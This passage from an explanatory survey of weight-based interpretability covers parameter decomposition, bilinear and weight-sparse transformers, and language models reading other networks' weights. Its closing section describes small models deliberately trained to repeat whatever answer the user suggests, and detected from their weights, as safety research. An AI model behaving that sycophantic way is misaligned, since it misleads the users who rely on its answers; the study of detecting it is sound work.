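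If a subcomponent does only one job, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents in the third layer's feed-forward output matrix that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to colons elsewhere. They replaced the U of one of these subcomponents with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

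They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to a matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as similar to those of fine-tuning and says a gap in performance remains.

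The researchers chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an edit would work. But it shows that they understood this subcomponent well enough to choose new weights for it without any training.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The original model's loss is 2.71. These are the losses when Bushnaq and colleagues left out Δ and kept different parts of the rest:

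| What they kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each one at strength g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. By this measure, a rise from 2.71 to 3.02 is large, because the original model had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. What it learned in the remaining 92% may be what someone reading the weights most wants to find.

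Adversarial strengths do far more damage. The researchers searched for strengths that would disrupt the output across a batch of 128 texts, changing only parts that the method had marked as unneeded:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the output is far worse than if all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary were given the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

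Perfect robustness isn't the right target either. Suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. This interference cancels out, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the logit by 5. Using the same r's across many texts makes such accidental interference harder to exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues still don't know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single texts can safely be combined, and they expect theirs could be made considerably more robust.

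Transcoders in their usual form raised the loss more than the decomposition did for the same number of active parts. Training them directly on the model's output reversed this in some tests, where they raised the loss by about 0.23 and the decomposition raised it by 0.42. But those transcoders had always received the original model's activations. When each received the output of the ones before it instead, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. The decomposition's rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all such tests, so it more reliably shows how the model itself calculates.

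Repeating the decomposition from a different random start gives partly different subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between best matches was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. For ordinary transcoder features, it was 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case no single subcomponent is the only correct unit in which the model stores something.

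The researchers also acknowledge that rank one is only a proxy for simplicity, and that some subcomponents still have two unrelated functions, depending on whether V·x is positive or negative. They haven't worked out how subcomponents combine inside the feed-forward nonlinearity, and they barely tuned the procedure that groups subcomponents from different matrices into larger mechanisms.

Splitting the weights takes a lot of computation for such a small model. The main run used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself was trained on. Each step also involved repeated passes to find adversarial strengths. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the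 largest language models, which is a serious obstacle to using it on models the size of DeepSeek's.

### Decomposing only what one task needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that process a chosen kind of text. They train on the chosen text and general text together. The ordinary method works poorly when run on the chosen text alone, because the subcomponents can then do anything on other inputs. On the chosen text, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output while an adversary weakens Δ. On general text, Δ stays fully on and handles everything else.

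They applied this to Bushnaq and colleagues' model using CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The process used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it mostly predicted "the".

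Some of the subcomponents are very specific. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it harms predictions only for CSS. But removing all 1,638 wouldn't delete only the model's knowledge of CSS, because many of them also process other text.

The method also works on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers chose two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased that line's completion with almost no effect on other text.

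They then swapped the U vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, rescaling them to match. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than deleting subcomponents, because training never optimised them to work after a swap. However, this is an easy case, with two short memorised sequences.

Decomposing a model on a narrow choice of text can merge parts that a full decomposition separates. In the four-layer model, the two import lines gave 77 subcomponents, while the same lines use 1,708 in the full decomposition. The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If two parts of a model do the same job and either is enough, training can keep one and leave the other in Δ. This happened in a toy network that Vigouroux and Sharkey built to do one job twice, and they found preliminary signs of it for CSS.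 Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would require finding both copies.

### An open bracket as a state

The closest thing to a world model in these results is the model's record of whether a "<" is still open. The symbols "<" and ">" change this state of the text, and the model uses information about it to predict what comes next.

The bracket example is a weak case of a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which excludes any state that an equally simple function can compute from the input. With one kind of bracket, subtracting the number of ">" symbols from the number of "<" symbols is enough to compute the state. Nested brackets of several kinds would be a better test, because the model would have to keep track of their order. Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the information about the bracket without replacing it. Changing a recorded "<" to a "[" and getting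 the model to output "]" would be closer to the edits on Othello-GPT's board.

The links from "princess" to "her" and from numpy to "np" are associations between words. They show that the method can find particular facts in the weights, but they don't describe a state that changes or a rule for changing it.

Decomposing Othello-GPT and the taxi network would be more informative, because researchers already have directions for their squares and intersections and could compare each U and V with those directions. In the taxi network, subcomponents that each served a single street would suggest that the weights store the map street by street, while subcomponents that served many blocks would suggest a more general rule for moving through the city.

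## Networks trained so that their weights can be read

Parameter decomposition searches a trained network's weights for simpler pieces. Researchers can also change a network's design before training it so that its weights are easier to read. Bilinear layers do this by leaving out a nonlinearity, and weight-sparse transformers do it by keeping nearly all weights at zero.

### A layer made of products

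Most deployed language models use gated feed-forward blocks. A gated block multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, and passes one of the two results through a nonlinear function σ. It then multiplies the results entry by entry (⊙) and applies an output matrix P. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested leaving out σ:

```
gated:      P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]
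bilinear:   P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]
```

The bilinear layer still isn't linear, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input. But everything it computes is a sum of products of two inputs, and a matrix can hold the coefficients. Take any output direction u, such as the unembedding vector for a token. The amount that the layer writes along u is

```
xᵀBx,    B = Σ cₐ·wₐvₐᵀ
```

where wₐ and vₐ are the weights of neuron a in W and V, and cₐ is how strongly that neuron writes along u.

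Suppose the layer has one neuron, with w = (2, 1), v = (1, 2) and c = 1. Its output is

```
(2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

B  =   2   4        symmetric form  =   2     2.5
       1   2                            2.5   2
```

The 4 and the 1 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters, and replacing each with 2.5 changes nothing. The symmetric matrix has the eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 4.5 and the eigenvector (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −0.5. The output is therefore

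```
4.5·(0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂)² − 0.5·(0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂)²
```

On the inputs 3 and 1, this is 36 − 1 = 35, the same as 7 × 5 from the original formula. The neuron responds mainly to the sum of its inputs, and ignoring the second eigenvector here would change the result by only 1. Squaring removes the sign, so the inputs −3 and −1 also give 35.

The same steps work with any number of neurons. The symmetric matrix depends only on what the layer computes along u, not on how that computation is split among the neurons, so a reader doesn't have to interpret them one by one. A weakness is that the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. If an output is the sum of the squares of two overlapping features, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two features, so neither feature appears on its own.

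### Strokes, edges and "not"

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each handwritten digit class, they used its unembedding vector as u, found the eigenvectors, and drew them as pictures using the embedding weights. This analysis required no input images.

For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but generally detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. In a clothing classifier, the main eigenvectors detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful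 of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, so these few eigenvectors capture nearly everything the networks use.

The pictures also revealed overfitting. Without random noise in the training images, the eigenvectors focused on certain outlying pixels. Adding noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Test accuracy was between 97.2% and 98.1% at every noise level reported, so it barely reflected this difference.

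A harder test came from a 2023 challenge to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The hidden rule was to answer "true" for images similar to one particular picture of a 1, or to its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the picture. This eigenvector detects both the picture and its negative because of the squaring.

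In a small language model, the researchers found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after a word such as "not". A layer that multiplies features can do this by adding −2ns to s, where n is 1 after a negation and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for good and −1 for bad. This reverses the sign of s after a negation and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The input and output features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The weights then give one number for each combination of two input features and an output feature. The researchers could read these interactions from the weights, but they had to run the model to find the features.

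In Pearce and colleagues' language models, bilinear layers reached the same loss as ordinary gated ones in the same training time, and a marginally worse loss on the same amount of data. Depth is a bigger problem, because it makes the weights harder to read. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two in a row multiply them in fours, and ten multiply them in groups of 1,024. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the design to attention and describes how to store the whole network's coefficients as smaller tables, one for each layer, because the full table would be too large to write out. This makes some calculations possible, but a person still can't look through the coefficients the way they can look through the eigenvectors for the digit 5.

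### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, left the transformer's calculations mostly unchanged and restricted its weights. They trained models on Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program tightens the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. It also allows only about one activation in four to be nonzero at the points where blocks read, compute and write.

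The limit makes it harder for a network to store its knowledge in arbitrary coordinates. In the ring of rooms, a network allowed only four nonzero weights would have to use the plain transition matrix instead of the rotated one. The limit also makes superposition harder, because spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections. The team's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* claims that the remaining interactions contain no interference weights, but the paper reports that some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

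To find the part of a model that does a particular job, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. They then froze the model's weights and trained an on-off switch for each node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The training minimizes the number of nodes left on while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

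Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same method found in a dense model (one with no limit on nonzero weights) that had the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's few nodes from the model severely damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

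The first feed-forward block contains two neurons that respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. When the model has to close the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

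The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following edges, without having thought of the task first. They spent about a day of work per circuit interpreting three of the simplest ones.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is inside another list. The model has to track how deeply the current position is nested, which is a simple state of the text.

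A channel in one attention head switches on at every opening bracket. The head attends to all tokens about equally, so it writes the average of this channel over the text to one number in the residual stream. A second head, two layers later, compares this number with a threshold and promotes "]]" only if the number is high enough. Here is how this would work with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

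| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] |

The last prediction is wrong. Gao and colleagues saw that the circuit would fail in this way, tested the complete model on long nested lists, and found that it failed too. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a flat list with "]]", and it did. Long nested lists even caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

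These tests are better evidence for the reading than the size of the circuit, because they use inputs that weren't used to find it. They also show how limited the model's record of nesting is. The circuit described here subtracts nothing when a bracket closes, so it has no transition model, only a rough substitute for the state that works on typical code. It is also harder to find from the weights alone. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

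A third circuit comes closer to storing a fact and retrieving it later. When code sets the variable "current" to either "set()" or an empty string, the model has to store the variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, another head attends to the position holding the copied name and retrieves the type.

### The price of zeros

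A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, partly because of hardware. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers are about 16 times as fast as everything else, but they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

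In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but also makes the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. However, the researchers say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable is still an unsolved problem.

### Small circuits that mislead

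Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer versions of these models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models all had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third. The circuits looked sensible, but several tests suggested that they didn't show what the full models were doing.

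One test used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation of "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if a girl's name replaced "leo". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but a method that only uncovered what the model already did shouldn't have found any circuit for it.

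Pruning can also change how the parts work. In one full model, an attention head attended to the name to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so its head attended to all tokens equally, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

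The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first name, but every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong.

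Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't claim that sparse training is a mistake. An important difference between the studies is that Drori set the removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later concluded that averages might have been more faithful, although they add about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. One researcher replied to the post that zeros had generally given them larger circuits, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

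Another reply came from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition and had seen similar problems there. The researcher suggested using the adversarial test from that work, which guards against removing parts whose effects happen to cancel.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted new failures of the full model. Without such a test, a circuit's small size and a plausible explanation of how it works aren't enough to show that it is faithful to the full model.

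### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data, without choosing a task.

Their program sets one feed-forward weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function, for a weight in OpenAI's sparse model, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

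To score a function, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the function returns "true", and then everywhere except where it returns "false":

```
recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where true − original loss) / D
inverse  = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where false − original loss) / D
score    = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)
```

D is the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. Suppose D is 0.001. If the loss is 0.0001 above the original when the weight works only where the function is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 0.00085 above the original when the weight works only where the function is false, inverse is 0.15. The score is then 0.85. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its function is true for at most half of all tokens. Without the limit on tokens, a function that is always true would get a perfect score.

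These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are Drori's. The last column is the most useful, because much of the dense models' apparent success came from luck with particular samples. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. They differ by up to about 30 points on the looser tests, but the order of the four models stays the same.

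Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to explain, but at least 85% of the nonzero ones failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have roles that the functions can't express. The functions rarely depended on tokens more than two or three positions away, and none tracked anything across a passage, such as whether a string was still open, even though OpenAI's researchers had found a circuit that tracks this. A passing score also shows only when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out is different from what the weight computes.

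### Reaching models that already exist

Both designs apply to new models, but most of the models people want to understand are dense and already trained. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a bilinear block usually requires training from scratch. In *Weight-Based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) report fine-tuning an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one, which may avoid this. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone reading the new model's weights to understand the old model would have to show that both work the same way.

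Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one without changing the dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", one before each attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training penalizes inaccurate conversion. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of mixtures of the two models, in which one starts the calculation and the other finishes it.

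A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and pass the change through the bridge. In one test, both models had four layers and the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to the value it would have for a single mark. After the bridge converted this change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write one, though the effect was weaker.

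This tests the dense model's activations but doesn't read its weights. The two models could represent the type of quotation mark in matching ways and still compute it differently. The researchers call the results preliminary, and training a sparse partner for an entire frontier model would take far too much computation. They suggest training one on a narrow but important kind of text instead, such as cases of deception or refusal. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the extra computation that sparse partners require and propose extracting circuits by decomposing the dense model's weights.

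## Reading released language models without running them

Researchers can also read a released dense model's weights directly, because its files contain every matrix and multiplying matrices doesn't require running the model.

### From matrices to lists of words

For one attention head, Elhage and colleagues' matrix product UOVE is a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the table for a single head would have more than 16 billion entries. Researchers therefore compute only the rows they care about or look only at the largest entries.

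*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to feed-forward blocks, mainly those of GPT-2 medium. As in the work on Othello-GPT, multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron promotes. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The assumption is reasonable because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, but a middle layer can also use directions that match no word.

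*The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (Millidge and Black, 2022) first split matrices such as OV into modes. Each mode of OV has a direction that the head reads and a direction that it writes, and the unembedding turns the write direction into a list of tokens. Many of these lists in GPT-2 had a clear theme, but a theme is weak evidence of what a head does when the model runs. The directions within one decomposition also can't overlap the way features do, a limit shared by the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer.

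### Scoring one head

Elhelo and Geva (2024) made such readings easier to test in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, starts with pairs of words that define an operation, such as countries and their capitals. For each pair, it computes the first word's row of the head's table and checks whether the second word is among the row's k highest entries. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass.

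Here is part of one head's table, with invented numbers:

| Attended token | Paris | Tokyo | Cairo | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Egypt | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With k = 1, France and Japan pass but Egypt fails because its highest entry is Paris, so the score is 2/3. With k = 2, all three pass.

The score describes what the head would write if it attended to a country. It leaves out QᵀK, so it doesn't show whether the head does attend to one. Earlier layers may also have changed the vector for "Egypt" by the time the head runs. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the scores with behaviour for 20 operations in six models, ranging from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to a version of Llama 3.1 (70 billion). The scores correlated with what the heads wrote when the models ran, and removing high-scoring heads damaged performance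 on the matching tasks.

A second version of the method starts from a head and uses another language model to describe the head's strongest token pairs. Human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. Both versions examine one head at a time and cover only operations that token pairs can express, so they miss anything that several heads compute together.

A head that turns countries into capitals stores associations between words, like the link from "numpy" to "np". These associations fall short of a world model, since they don't include, for example, where Paris and Cairo are.

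### Maps and dates

The best-known evidence for a map in released models comes from their activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran Llama 2 models on place names and trained linear probes on the activations to predict latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the probes on the 70-billion-parameter model had an R² above 0.9. Similar probes predicted dates, such as when historical figures died.

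Gurnee and Tegmark examined weights in only one part of the paper, where they looked for neurons whose input weights resembled a probe's direction. They found some whose activations tracked location or date. As with the Othello neurons, the researchers needed activations to find the direction before they could compare weights with it.

The main objection is that word counts already contain much of this geography, so the model may not meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that it be learned. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan estimated the relative positions of American cities from how words occur together in newspapers. Nearby cities share rivers, sports rivals and weather, so their names appear near similar words.

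A researcher could test the embedding matrix without running the model by fitting coordinates to the embeddings of some place names and predicting the coordinates of others. Accurate predictions would show that the weights contain geographic information, but it could have come from the same word counts. The more important question is whether later layers add any. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes improved through roughly the first half of the layers, which suggests that later layers do, though some of the improvement may come from joining the pieces of names that span several tokens.

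This objection doesn't apply to spatial relations given in the prompt, because word counts from the training data can't determine where an object is in a newly invented scene. Tehenan and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to find objects' positions from such descriptions and used interventions to test whether the model relied on them. This evidence is closer to that from Othello-GPT, and it also comes from activations.

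### A language model that learns to multiply

Researchers could train one network to interpret another's weights instead of choosing which matrices to multiply. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, notes that much of the earlier work of this kind recovered training settings or predicted test performance, which falls far short of explaining what a network does.

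In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained the open-weight language model Qwen 2.5 3B to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A small trained adapter converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector that Qwen can process like a token, with a tag for the matrix it came from. Each training step uses a different small transformer, so Qwen can't memorise particular weights.

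The language model learned to multiply a given matrix and vector. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to simulate a whole feed-forward block in a single pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The block adds its result to its input h, and the model had learned a shortcut that relies on h alone. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier using only h, without any of the block's weights, gets 45.1%.

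The researchers then broke the calculation into steps. The language model did five multiplications, one per pass, and ordinary code applied the nonlinearities and passed each result to the next step. This reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers that the model hadn't seen. Code could also have done the multiplications exactly, so the experiment mainly shows where the language model failed. It could use individual weight matrices but couldn't chain several operations in one pass.

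### Naming a game from its weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write small networks without special training for the task. They gave it the weights as text and called the activity weight-space programming. Without tools, Astra named the games that four small networks had learned to play. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, points out that most of their tests had one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules or controls.

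In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test. They report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

The task is easier than it sounds because every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Each network takes in a 10×10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labels these channels. If a kind of object never appears on a square, the weights from that input receive no updates in training and keep their small starting values. Plotting the size of the weights shows where objects appeared, and a person can easily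 spot the row along which the paddle moves in Breakout.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three more games and gave each network to Astra three times. For one of the games, Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. In an earlier network that had less training and used only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six. But it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the "do nothing" action is what whacks the mole.

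In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. In the third, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra identified this in one of three attempts.

Astra recovered the positions of objects much more reliably than the effects of actions. In the terms used for Sokoban, it read some of the layout of the state and little of the transition model. Some of the missing rules may not be in these networks, since a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing who fires them. The test would be fairer if researchers first established which rules each network had learned.

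Language models read networks much better when a language model has written the weights. Astra wrote a network for Breakout in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero and the units act as switches. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated this network into a Python program, using code to analyse the weights but not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which agents wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks. A fresh session could rebuild each transformer with perfect accuracy from a description of at most 200 words. Such networks could help test interpretability methods, because their mechanisms are known, but they are poor evidence about trained networks. The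 Breakout networks that Takehi's group trained by reinforcement learning have hardly any zeros, and nobody planned what their units would do.

### Familiar answers

A reader can also get the right answer by recognising a common training set-up. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. Several of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Claude recognised the dataset and found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals.

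Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the group at its new positions by reading the weights, but it named the outputs from memory, as if they were in the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

On less familiar data, the names were wrong from the start. Claude mistook a network trained on fast-food photographs for a CIFAR-10 network. It made the same mistake with a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy, naming the output for trees "frog". Claude's local arithmetic was often good. For example, it correctly inferred from statistics stored in the normalisation layers that one barely trained network had gone through about three updates. Most of these tests were single attempts, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader.

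Kundu found the same habit when Claude tried to identify networks that control simple physical systems. To hide which task each network had learned, he padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs, then noticed that this was the standard shape for a task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With different padding, it was right in all seven attempts where it mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in the other 21.

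Results were mixed for Atari networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no grid layout to turn into a picture. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never when it was Ms. Pac-Man. It correctly identified the bytes with the largest weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then matched those bytes to entries it remembered from published lists of what each byte contains.

A language model used to read a released model's weights may have trained on papers about that model, so it may remember the positions those papers report instead of finding them in the weights. The remedy is to change the coordinates so that remembered positions are useless. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) does this by rotating and reordering the hidden dimensions of its test networks.

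### Copying heads from matrix products

Kundu's most convincing result used the same matrix products as Elhage and colleagues. He trained three small language models, one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. He then removed everything that linked them to particular characters, including the embedding and unembedding. That left four layers of six heads each, with 7.1 million parameters. Claude's task was to find the induction heads. It could analyse the weights in Python but not run any part of the network.

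Induction takes two heads. In the text "A B … A", an earlier head copies information about A to the position of B. A later head at the second A then looks for a position that carries this information, finds B, and copies it as the prediction. In the weights, the later head's keys have to respond to what the earlier head writes. If x is the vector at the second A, y is the vector at the first A, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later heads, the score for attending to B includes

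```
xᵀ (Q₂ᵀK₂) (O₁V₁) y
```

Computing the matrix between x and y requires no text. If the two heads form an induction pair, the matrix should give high scores when x and y stand for the same character.

Claude chose this method in all 15 attempts, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Claude separated the directions that carry characters from those that carry positions, then compared pairs of heads with what random matrices would give. Kundu had run the complete models beforehand and found one strong induction head in each. Claude named that head every time, and every head it named had a higher measured score than any it left out.

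It also wrongly concluded that heads that attend to the previous token must be in the first layer, so in the Python model it never found the strongest one, which was in the third.

Claude also had to say what text each model was trained on, and it answered "English" all 15 times. Its analysis suggested that the Python model used about 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38, but it gave a reason to discount the difference. Claude was able to find a general mechanism from the products, but it did not identify the subject of the text.

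### Finding the altered model

Finding a hidden behaviour in a model before anyone runs it would be useful for safety work. Kundu trained three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified the second kind from the weights alone in all six attempts. Takehi's group had reported that Astra failed in all four of its attempts, but Kundu gave Claude the embedding and vocabulary, and it isn't clear that Astra had them.

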